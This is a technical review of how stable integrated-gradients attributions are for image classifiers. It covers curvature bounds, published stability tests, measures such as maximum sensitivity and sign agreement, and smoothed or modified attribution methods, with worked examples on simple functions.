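According to *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025), any argument that assumes a uniform Lipschitz constant for the gradient fails once inputs cross the boundaries where units switch, whatever the network's depth or training. The paper adds that this does not imply that ReLU models are unstable. It recommends stating stability for particular paths or regions. A limit on p is a condition of this type.

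### Curvature as the cause

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs imperceptibly so that their attribution maps resembled chosen target maps while the network's output hardly changed. They explain this by the curvature of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output as x. The gradient at each point is perpendicular to this surface, so the more sharply the surface bends, the more a small move along it turns the gradient.

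The principal curvatures measure how sharply a surface bends in different directions. For F = x₁² + x₂², the surfaces of equal output are circles, and a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. Moving 0.1 along a circle turns the gradient by about 6 degrees if the radius is 1, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

Their theorem covers networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU with the formula ln(1 + e^(βu))/β. The larger β is, the more closely softplus follows ReLU. If n(x) is the gradient divided by its length, then for two nearby inputs p and q with the same output,

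‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × D(p, q) ≤ βC × D(p, q)

Here λ is the largest principal curvature in magnitude, D(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The limit grows with β and diverges as softplus approaches ReLU. The route along a strongly curved surface can also be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two almost identical images may have very different gradients.

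The theorem requires the surface to be connected near p and the gradient not to vanish there. The two inputs in the |x₁ − x₂| example don't meet the first requirement, because the inputs with output 0.01 form two separate parallel lines. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound that doesn't require a constant output. The bound uses the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. If it never exceeds H*, the gradient changes by at most H* times the length of any curve between the two inputs.

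Both results concern the plain gradient, but they extend to integrated gradients because H* can replace L_g in the bound on the attributions. The curvature then matters along the whole line from the baseline to the photograph, not only near the photograph. A network might respond almost linearly to small changes in a photograph but have strong curvature at 30 percent brightness, where the output is still rising. Perturbing the photograph by δ moves that darker image by 0.3δ, which may be enough to change the path-averaged gradient.

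Lower curvature limits how much an attribution changes but doesn't prevent its sign from flipping. Replacing both ReLU units in |x₁ − x₂| with softplus (β = 100) gives L_g = 100. The attributions are then 0.240 and −0.238 for (1, 0.99), and −0.238 and 0.240 for (0.99, 1). Both signs still flip, but each attribution changes by 0.48, compared with 1.99 for ReLU. This is within the bound of about 0.71.

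### The constants in a deep network

Many recent image networks use smooth activation functions, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes such functions as now the norm. A network built only from smooth operations has a finite L_g on the limited range of valid pixel values, but the value of L_g is usually unknown. The same paper, which derives a bound for its own method from L_f and L_g, calls both constants generally intractable for deep networks.

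In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues derived an upper limit for fully connected networks from the weights and the activation function. It is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the product of all the layers' weight norms, with those up to the layer in question squared, and the largest second derivative of the activation function, which is β/4 for softplus. With ten layers, a norm of 3 for each and β = 1, the limit is about 1.3 billion. A feature with a path-averaged gradient of 0.25 would then have a guaranteed sign only for perturbations shorter than 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The limit helps to explain why smaller weights make explanations more stable, but it is too large to certify the sign of a pixel's attribution.

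Measuring the curvature directly also takes a lot of computation. Computing the exact Hessian at one input takes one backward pass through the network per input value, or 150,528 passes for the colour image above. The 2020 paper therefore estimates the Hessian's norm from random vectors, using two backward passes per vector. This gives the curvature at a single point, whereas L_g is the largest value over a whole region, and checking a finite number of points can easily miss the most curved part.

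An estimate for one chosen pixel i takes less computation. If Aᵢ is the pixel's path-averaged gradient and ∇Aᵢ is the gradient of Aᵢ with respect to the whole input, then |Aᵢ|/‖∇Aᵢ‖ approximates the length of the shortest perturbation that flips the sign of Aᵢ. In the interaction example, this gives the correct value, 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The estimate isn't a guarantee, because it assumes that Aᵢ changes at a constant rate.

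An estimate based on the attribution's gradient can fail completely for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In the |x₁ − x₂| example, ∇A₁ is zero at (1, 0.99), which suggests that no perturbation can flip the sign of A₁, but one of length 0.014 does. The 2019 search for manipulated images needed useful second derivatives, so Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus during the search and then tested the resulting images on the original network.

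### Fault of the explanation or report of the model?

An unstable map may accurately describe an unstable model. Lundstrom and colleagues expect integrated gradients to be more sensitive when the model is more sensitive. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) argues more generally that a model's local behaviour can change abruptly, because of the task, the model's complexity or its lack of robustness, and that a faithful explanation must then change abruptly too. Instability can therefore be a failure or a desired property. The paper also warns that users may take an unstable explanation as proof that the model is unfair and reject the whole system.

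Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, apply this argument to stability tests. Most tests choose perturbed inputs that are numerically or visually close to the original and assume that the network treats them as similar. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per value changed the predicted class of about half the noisy images, and noise of at most 0.06 changed it for 85 percent. If the network treats the original and perturbed images differently, a difference between their maps exposes a weakness of the network, not of the attribution method. They propose comparing maps only between inputs that are close to each other and have the same predicted class and similar logits for it.

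This proposal removes the clearest cases of model failure, but similar logits don't imply similar gradients. The inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) have exactly the same output under |x₁ − x₂|, so they count as similar under any limit on the difference in logits, even though the model's response to each feature reverses between them. Kiourti and colleagues also allow a large difference in logits in their experiments, which makes the criterion there little stricter than requiring the same predicted class.

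In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the model's internal representation or the output. None of these changes would be large enough to justify the flip in the attributions for |x₁ − x₂|. The input changes by 0.01 per feature, the two hidden units go from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), and the output doesn't change.

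The example can help to settle how much of the instability belongs to the model, because other measures are available for the same function:

| Quantity for x₁ | Input (1, 0.99) | Input (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at the input | 1 | −1 |
| Removal effect | −0.98 | −0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | −0.99 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.01 | 0 |

The flip correctly reflects the derivative, which does reverse, but it is misleading about what happens when x₁ returns to its baseline value. That change raises the output by almost 1 in both cases, so the model's reliance on x₁ in this sense has hardly changed, and the positive attribution at (1, 0.99) has the wrong sign.

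A small change of the input barely moves Baseline Shapley attributions, although Baseline Shapley is also an average of monotone path methods. It averages differences between outputs and never uses a gradient. Each output changes by at most L_f‖δ‖, so each attribution changes by at most 2L_f‖δ‖, even for a ReLU network. An exact calculation takes a lot of computation, though, because it needs the output for every combination of features.

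The model therefore can't be the only cause of the flip. The attributions jump because the straight path from the baseline to the input runs beside the model's kink. Sarpong and Commey similarly trace adversarial manipulation, among other failures, to the assumptions built into attribution methods. The flip is informative about the model if the question is how the output responds as the whole image brightens from black. To learn what a pixel contributes to the finished photograph, it is better to compare the effect of removing it before and after the perturbation. If that effect keeps its sign while the attribution flips, the flip reflects the path more than the network's use of the pixel.

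## What have stability tests on image networks found?

Researchers have tested the stability of integrated gradients on trained image networks since 2017, usually by changing a photograph slightly and comparing the attribution maps before and after. The maps often change a great deal, even when the predicted class stays the same. It is much less clear how often the signs change, because most tests compare magnitudes or rankings.

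### Photographs that look the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that two photographs can look identical to a person and have the same predicted class but very different attribution maps. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, and computed integrated gradients with 100 steps and a baseline of the mean colour. In the comparison they describe in most detail, no pixel value changed by more than 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255.

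Some perturbations were random, with each value going up or down by the full amount. Others came from a search that spent 300 rounds changing the photograph in the direction that altered the map most, then kept the most damaging result that left the predicted class unchanged. One version of the search moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Another raised the attributions in a chosen region, and for a photograph of a truck it shifted the map's emphasis to a cloud above the truck.

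Ghorbani and colleagues compared the maps by their Spearman rank correlation and by the overlap between their lists of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. The correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. After random perturbations of 8 steps, the average overlap was below 30 percent for integrated gradients, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. Two unrelated lists would share about 2 percent, because the images have about 50,000 pixels.

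The perturbations found by the searches changed the maps far more than random noise did on both measures. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, both on ImageNet and on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 maps were also more stable overall, which fits the researchers' argument that fragility grows with the number of input values. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also compared the direction in which the map changes fastest with the direction in which the prediction score does. The two can be perpendicular, so a perturbation can alter the map while hardly affecting the prediction.

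Although the overlap was below 30 percent, random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, only small patches. A list of the top 1,000 pixels can lose many entries when neighbouring pixels swap ranks, and a viewer may not notice the difference in the map.

These results don't show whether signs are stable, because Ghorbani and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution before measuring agreement. If a perturbation changed the attributions from (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) to (−0.3, 0.2, −0.1), both measures would show perfect agreement.

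### Changes of encoding and settings

A map can also change when neither the picture nor the network's behaviour does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift, w a unit's weights and b its original bias, the new bias is b − w·m, so

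w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The second network therefore has the same outputs and gradients as the first for every picture. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should then produce the same map for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero failed this test. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the experiment in effect replaced a black baseline with a white one. The maps were identical when the baseline was instead the lowest pixel value in each encoding, which is black in both.

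They then added a picture of a checkered box to every image and compensated for it in the same way. The box appeared in the attribution maps for every integrated-gradients baseline they tried. The maps would have stayed the same if the baseline x′ had received the same shift m as the image x, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. The experiment therefore exposes a mistake in specifying the baseline more than an instability in the formula. The mistake is easy to make because many image networks subtract the mean colour from each photograph, so an array of zeros represents that mean colour rather than black.

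In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of several attribution methods while keeping the photographs unchanged. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each, which had learned to withstand images perturbed to cause errors by training on them. Their most striking results were for methods other than integrated gradients. For example, the maps from LIME, which hides random regions of the image, often changed when only the random seed was different.

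For integrated gradients, Bansal and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 100 and varied only the number of trials, or repeated calculations whose results are averaged. With more trials, the maps of an ordinary network grew more similar to gradient-times-input maps of its adversarially trained counterpart. They warn that this could give users false confidence in the ordinary network's robustness. The explanation may be harmless, since averaging removes noise, and two less noisy maps of the same photograph are likely to resemble each other more. The experiment doesn't show how much an integrated-gradients map depends on the number of steps, or how much it varies between repetitions with the same settings.

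### Three measures of stability

More recent tests measure the largest change in the map within a given perturbation radius r, the largest change allowed to any input value. Let e(x) be the list of all attributions for the input x, and ‖e(x)‖ its length. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses three measures, each a maximum over all perturbations δ within the radius:

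| Measure | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | ‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ |
| Local Lipschitz constant | ‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ |
| Relative input stability | (‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ / ‖e(x)‖) / (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖) |

Lower values mean a more stable map. This is true of relative input stability too, despite its name, because it divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the input.

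For the logistic unit with weights 2 and −1 and input (1,1), for example, raising x₂ by 0.1 changes the map by a length of 0.028. Dividing this by the perturbation's length of 0.1 gives 0.28. The map changes by 5.3 percent and the input by 7.1 percent, a ratio of 0.76. The three measures are the largest such values over all perturbations within the radius.

No program can try every perturbation of a photograph, so the software takes the largest value in a sample of them. Even with sampling, a test on 100 photographs, with 50 perturbations of each and 200 integration steps, requires a million gradient calculations.

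### Random and chosen perturbations

The 2026 paper ran a test of exactly this size on six ImageNet classifiers. It used a black baseline and a radius of 0.1, with random perturbations drawn evenly from the allowed range. A second test used perturbations chosen to change the map while keeping the predicted class. The results for plain integrated gradients were:

| Network | Maximum sensitivity, random | Maximum sensitivity, chosen | Relative input stability, random | Relative input stability, chosen |
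|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 | 2.04 | 30.3 | 117.3 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 1.27 | 18.8 | 65.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 23.1 | 40.6 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 1.29 | 20.6 | 52.3 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 1.17 | 134.2 | 65.5 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 42.1 | 77.7 |

ResNet101 and MobileNetV4, the only two of these networks with ReLU units, have the highest maximum sensitivity in both tests, as one would expect from the kinks in ReLU networks. However, relative input stability doesn't show the same pattern, and six networks that also differ in size and design are too few to isolate the effect of the activation function.

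The paper repeated the random test on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, with five other networks. Maximum sensitivity ranged from 0.17 to 1.55 and relative input stability from 6.4 to 23.8, so the instability isn't specific to ImageNet.

The paper searched for damaging perturbations from three random starting points for each photograph, with 100 steps each. The search increased the angle between the original map and the new one, with a penalty if another class overtook the predicted one. If a perturbation still changed the predicted class, the paper shrank it until the original class was restored. Maximum sensitivity was 1.8 to 3.7 times as high as in the random test. A larger change may be possible, because the search maximised the angle between the maps and not the length of the change.

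For EVA-02, relative input stability was better under the chosen perturbations than under random ones, although an attack should make it worse. The figures for chosen perturbations are medians over the photographs. If the figures for random perturbations are means, a few photographs with very small attributions could explain the discrepancy, because the measure divides by the length of the original attribution map.

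The random test also does not require the predicted class to stay the same. Random noise can change the class, as in the example from Kiourti and colleagues, so some of the instability may be a correct response to a changed prediction. The test with chosen perturbations avoids this problem by keeping the predicted class the same.

Random noise is also a weak test of the worst case for a single pixel. Suppose a pixel's path-averaged gradient depends equally strongly on all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph. Random changes to those values mostly cancel out. If all the changes push the gradient in the same direction, their effect is about 270 times the largest effect typically found among 50 random perturbations. The measured increase for whole maps was much smaller, perhaps because random noise already changes most pixels' attributions a little. A search that targets one pixel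 could flip the sign of its attribution far more easily than either test suggests.

### How large is a radius of 0.1?

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets each value change by up to 25.5 of the 255 brightness steps, about three times the 8-step limit in the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues. The typical change is smaller, about 15 steps, because the random perturbations are spread evenly over the allowed range. Noise of this size would normally be visible as grain.

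But many classifiers receive standardised pixel values, calculated by subtracting the mean colour and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. On that scale, a radius of 0.1 is only about 6 brightness steps and would be hard to see. The reported stability figures are compatible with either scale, so the 2026 results could show instability under visible grain or under nearly invisible noise, depending on which scale the radius applies to.

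### Problems with the measures

Maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant depend on the size of the attributions. Multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies both measures by ten, although the picture would look the same after normal scaling. This matters when comparing methods, as the random test on ResNet101 shows. Its other five methods are modifications of integrated gradients or of the plain gradient:

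| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularized integrated gradients | 0.000086 | 1.07 |
| Important Direction Gradient Integration | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.14 | 102.3 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 12.5 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.37 | 88.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 30.3 |

The paper's own method, the first in the table, scores about 116 times better than the next best on maximum sensitivity, but only about 12 times better on relative input stability, which adjusts for the size of the map. The other methods also rank differently on the two measures. Integrated gradients has the worst maximum sensitivity on all six networks, but the worst relative input stability only on ViT-Base and EVA-02.

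The size of the attributions isn't entirely arbitrary, though. Integrated gradients and the entropy-regularized version both satisfy completeness, so their attributions add up to the same total. Integrated gradients can reach that total with much larger attributions because large positive and negative values cancel in the sum. A method that avoids this cancellation has smaller attributions for a good reason, and it scores better on an absolute measure.

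But a map with no information in it also scores well on these measures. Suppose a method divides the output equally among all 150,528 values, whatever the photograph shows. If noise lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.8 and the output at the baseline is zero, the change in the map has a length of only 0.00026. Adjusting for size doesn't solve this. With pixel values whose root mean square is 0.5, the relative change in the map would be about equal to the relative change in the input, which gives a score close to 1. A good stability score therefore means little unless the map also passes a test of whether it identifies the pixels that matter.

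In the random test, the local Lipschitz constant and maximum sensitivity should not count as separate evidence, because they differ by a nearly constant factor for each network. With 150,528 input values, all random perturbations have nearly the same length. For ResNet101, the expected length is 0.1/√3 × √150,528 = 22.4, and dividing the reported maximum sensitivity by the reported Lipschitz constant gives the same number.

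Relative input stability has a different weakness, which follows from the shift that Kindermans and colleagues studied. Subtracting the mean colour from every photograph, and adjusting the network and the baseline to match, does not change the map or how it responds to perturbations. But it shortens the input vector x, and the measure is proportional to ‖x‖, so if the root mean square of the pixel values falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the measure halves. Comparisons between networks that encode their pixels differently are therefore unreliable.

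### A test with two verdicts

Measures of stability can also disagree about whether a change to the network helps. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks normally and adversarially on FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). They computed attribution maps for 1,000 test images that every version of the network classified correctly. Random noise that left the predicted class unchanged altered gradient-based maps less in the adversarially trained networks, as measured by SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

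By relative output stability, however, adversarial training made integrated gradients less stable. This metric divides the relative change in the attribution map by the change in the network's logits, so lower values are better. It rose from 7.26 to 9.19 on FMNIST, from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.56 to 5.60 on ImageNette.

Bhusal and colleagues see a trade-off in which maps become more stable relative to the input but less stable relative to the output. The lower output stability may partly result from dividing by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is meant to reduce that change, which raises the ratio even if the map changes no more than before. The increase on ImageNette is also under 1 percent, too small to support a strong conclusion. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal activations lowered the three values slightly, to 8.56, 4.36 and 5.57.

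Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unperturbed photographs, from 90.9 to 80.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 70.8 percent on ImageNette.

### Counting the signs

None of these measures counts sign flips. Suppose a map has the attributions 1 and 0.01. If they become 0.9 and 0.01, the change has length 0.1 and neither sign flips. If they become 1 and −0.09, the change also has length 0.1, but the second attribution changes sign.

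A sign-agreement rate measures this directly. For one perturbation δ, it is the share of features that keep their sign among those with an attribution larger in magnitude than a threshold t:

sign-agreement rate = (number of features with |IGᵢ(x)| > t whose sign is the same at x + δ) / (number of features with |IGᵢ(x)| > t)

The threshold excludes attributions so close to zero that numerical error could determine their sign. The average rate over many perturbations describes the typical case, and the lowest rate describes the worst perturbation tested.

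The rate of sign agreement can also give larger attributions more weight. If the attributions 0.5, 0.2, −0.02 and 0.01 become 0.45, 0.25, 0.01 and −0.01, only half of the signs agree. But the two features that keep their signs account for 96 percent of the total magnitude, so the sign changes would hardly mislead a reader of the map.

The rate of sign agreement expected by chance depends on the share of positive attributions in each map, so it isn't always 50 percent. If 80 percent of the attributions in each map are positive and the maps are otherwise unrelated, 68 percent of the signs will agree, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of positive attributions.

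A small change in the map on the existing measures does limit sign flips, because an attribution that flips must change by at least its own magnitude. If the map changes by 30 percent of its length, the flipped attributions can account for at most 9 percent of the sum of squared attributions, since 0.3² = 0.09.

For integrated gradients on ResNet101, the reported figures are compatible with any number of sign flips, even with this limit. A relative input stability of 30.3 implies that the map changed by roughly 3.5 times its own length if the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, or 1.7 times if the root mean square is 1. Two unrelated maps of equal length differ by only about 1.4 times that length. These changes are for the worst of 50 random perturbations, and a few extreme photographs may have inflated the average.

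Rank correlations offer indirect evidence of sign stability if the researchers kept the signs when ranking. For values centred on zero with a bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of c means that the signs agree at a rate of 1 − arccos(c)/π. This is 50 percent for a correlation of 0, 67 percent for 0.5 and 86 percent for 0.9. Attribution maps usually contain many tiny values and a few very large ones, so the conversion is only a rough guide, and it can fail completely. If the attributions 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, the ranking is unchanged but two of the three signs flip.

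Bansal and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each photograph and measured rank correlations for plain gradients, keeping the gradients' signs. The average correlation was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for ordinary networks must have been below 0.03. By the rough conversion above, the signs of their gradients agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Integrated gradients average many gradients along the path and may do better, but this experiment did not test them.

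According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This measures disagreement between methods on one input, so it doesn't show how stable one method is when the input is perturbed.

The perturbation radius affects the sign-agreement rate differently from the other measures. For F = |x₁ − x₂|, with baseline (0,0) and input (1, 0.99), both signs flip as soon as x₂ exceeds x₁:

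| Radius | Maximum sensitivity | Local Lipschitz constant | Average sign-agreement rate under random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 398 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 398 | 55% |

This map would appear perfectly stable in a test at a radius of 0.001. Increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 hardly changes the first two measures, because they depend only on the worst perturbation and a radius of 0.01 is already enough to cross the kink. Over the same range, the share of random perturbations that flip both signs rises from one in eight to almost half.

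## Do smoothing and modified formulas make the signs more reliable?

For F = |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0,0), integrated gradients give attributions of 1 and −0.99 at the input (1, 0.99), and −0.99 and 1 at (0.99, 1). Researchers have tried to remove such jumps by averaging over noise, changing the formula, or changing how the network is trained. Their tests mostly measure how much an attribution map changes or how well it ranks pixels. Much of the evidence about signs therefore has to come from analyzing the formulas.

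### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes many noisy copies of the input, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, treat it as a general procedure that works with any gradient-based method M:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × Σₙ M(x + εₙ)

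N is the number of copies, and each εₙ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level.

Suppose M is integrated gradients, F is |x₁ − x₂|, the input is (1, 0.99) and σ is 0.1. In 53 percent of the noisy copies, x₁ is larger and the attributions are close to 1 and −1. In the other 47 percent, they are close to −1 and 1. These proportions alone would give averages of about 0.056 and −0.056. But each feature tends to be above its mean in the copies where it is the larger one, which adds about 0.056 to both averages. The exact averages are 0.113 and 0.0005.

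At (0.99, 1) the two averages swap, so x₁'s attribution falls by only 0.112 between the two inputs, compared with 1.99 without smoothing. But the smoothed attributions add up to 0.113, while the output rises by only 0.01 from baseline to input. Completeness holds for each noisy copy, so the averaged map adds up to the copies' average output. That average is higher than the output at the original input because noise pushes the two features apart.

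| Noise level σ | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total | Fall in x₁'s attribution from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.525 | −0.511 | 0.014 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.0005 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.151 | 0.339 | 0.037 |

More noise makes the attributions more stable, but it also changes the sign of x₂'s attribution, which is negative at a noise level of 0.09 and positive at 0.11.

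The sign also depends on whether the baseline receives noise. If each copy's baseline gets the same noise as its input, the averages at σ = 0.1 are 0.028 and −0.028. These averages are the integrated gradients of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is F averaged over noisy copies of that point. They satisfy completeness for the smoothed function, but both signs still flip between (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1).

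All these averages assume infinitely many copies. With noise on the input only, one copy's attribution has a standard deviation of about 1, so the average over 50 copies has a standard error of 0.14. This is larger than x₁'s true average of 0.113, so the estimate is negative about 21 percent of the time. For x₂, the estimate is almost equally likely to be positive or negative, and its true average would be two standard errors from zero only with about 18 million copies. Fixing the random seed gives the same sign on every run but doesn't make that sign more likely to be correct.

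*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tested SmoothGrad combined with integrated gradients on six ImageNet classifiers. It used 10 noisy copies of each image with 20 integration steps each, to match the 200 gradient calculations of plain integrated gradients. Maximum sensitivity fell on every network, by 37 to 72 percent. Relative input stability, where lower is also better, improved on three networks and worsened on the other three, rising from 30.3 to 141.1 on ResNet101.

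Cancellation could explain the difference between the two measures. Averaging makes the attributions smaller, which lowers the absolute change in the map but not necessarily the change relative to the map's size. If the software draws new noise for every map, the sampling error from using only 10 copies also adds to the measured change.

### How much noise?

Goh and colleagues varied the noise level for a related method of their own, SmoothTaylor. It takes noisy copies z of the input and uses the gradient at each copy to estimate how the output changes from z back to x:

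SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = (1/R) × Σᵣ (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(z), with z = x + εᵣ

R is the number of copies. The method needs no separate baseline, because every noisy copy serves as one.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. They ranked square regions by average absolute attribution, replaced the top 30 with random values one after another, and measured the area under the curve of the remaining score. A lower area means a better ranking. They also measured roughness, the average difference between neighbouring pixels of the map at several resolutions. With 100 copies, the results were:

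| Noise level σ | Area, DenseNet121 | Area, ResNet152 | Roughness, DenseNet121 | Roughness, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 0.7 | 21.39 | 21.37 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

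Integrated gradients with a black baseline and 50 steps scored 23.63 and 22.87 on area. Averaging over 20 random-noise baselines lowered the scores to 21.43 and 21.02, close to the best SmoothTaylor results.

Goh and colleagues explain why very weak noise fails. A ReLU network divides its inputs into zones within which the gradient is constant. Weak noise leaves most copies in the original photograph's zone, so most of the gradients being averaged are the same. Strong noise moves the copies too far from the original for the linear estimate to hold. The zones differ in size between photographs, which suggests that no single noise level suits every photograph.

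They therefore searched for the best noise level for each photograph, in up to 20 rounds. The area fell to 19.55 and 19.30, but this was the same area the search had minimised. When the search minimised roughness instead, the maps became smoother but the area rose to 22.14 and 22.52, so smoother maps do not necessarily give better rankings.

None of this tests signs, and SmoothTaylor's signs have an unusual meaning because they depend on the curvature of the output, as signs do with a Gaussian-noise baseline. Since xᵢ − zᵢ is minus the noise, integration by parts shows that the exact average for a smooth model is −σ² times the average second derivative with respect to feature i. For |x₁ − x₂| at (1, 0.99), both features get about −0.056 when σ is 0.1.

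For the linear model F = x, the exact SmoothTaylor attribution is zero. With 100 copies and σ = 0.5, the computed value is random with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its sign is a coin toss. With a weight w the standard deviation is 0.05|w|, so absolute values still tend to be larger for features with larger weights. This may help to explain how the method can rank regions well while its signs mean little. (The theorem that relates SmoothTaylor to SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the noise instead of minus the noise, which would reverse every sign.)

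### Changing the path

Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives first, moves each pixel only towards its input value. Its path is therefore monotone, and the sign guarantee for monotone paths still applies.

When the derivative changes sign, the method's settings can determine the attribution's sign. Kapishnikov and colleagues let users add anchors, evenly spaced points where the path must return to the straight line. In the earlier example, F = −x₁ + 1.5·x₁·x₂ from (0,0) to (1,1), a version without anchors that moves one feature at a time gives x₁ an attribution of +0.5.

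With one anchor at (0.5, 0.5), the path first raises x₂ to 0.5. The derivative for x₁ is then −0.25, and raising x₁ to 0.5 contributes −0.125. At the anchor, x₁ has the smaller absolute derivative, so it moves first and contributes another −0.125. The total for x₁ is −0.25, the same as with integrated gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues recommend anchors to keep the path away from unrealistic images, but in this example adding one anchor flips the sign of x₁'s attribution.

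In Guided Integrated Gradients, a small change to the input can also abruptly change which pixels move next. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* excluded the method from its test with chosen perturbations because these discrete choices of pixels make the attributions discontinuous.

Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. A pixel's value can rise and then fall on the way, so the path isn't monotone and the sign guarantee no longer applies.

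Suppose a pixel lies in a dark detail on a bright object. Its value starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 as the object emerges from the blur, and falls to 0.4 as the detail appears. If the derivative is 1 during the rise and 3 during the fall, the attribution is 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.3. The attribution is negative even though the pixel ends above its starting value and the derivative is positive throughout.

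### Dropping the sign of the gradient

At each small step along the path, integrated gradients credits each feature with its derivative times the feature's change. Two other methods split the step's change in output, δF, among the features using nonnegative weights.

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) makes the weights proportional to the squared derivatives. Entropy-regularized integrated gradients (ERIG) uses

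ERIGᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ × δFₖ, with wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here k is the step number, gᵢ is the derivative for feature i at step k, and τ is a positive setting called the temperature. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions add up to the total change in output.

The ERIG paper derives the formula from an optimisation problem at each point of the path. The problem is to find the most even weights, measured by the entropy −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, that keep the weighted average of the squared derivatives above a chosen threshold. At the optimum, ln wᵢ equals a constant plus λgᵢ², where λ is the multiplier for the threshold. Setting τ = 1/λ and making the weights add up to 1 gives the formula. A low temperature τ concentrates the attribution on the features with the largest derivatives, and a high temperature spreads it evenly.

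Squaring removes the sign of each feature's derivative, so only the sign of δF remains. If the output rises steadily from baseline to input, no attribution can be negative.

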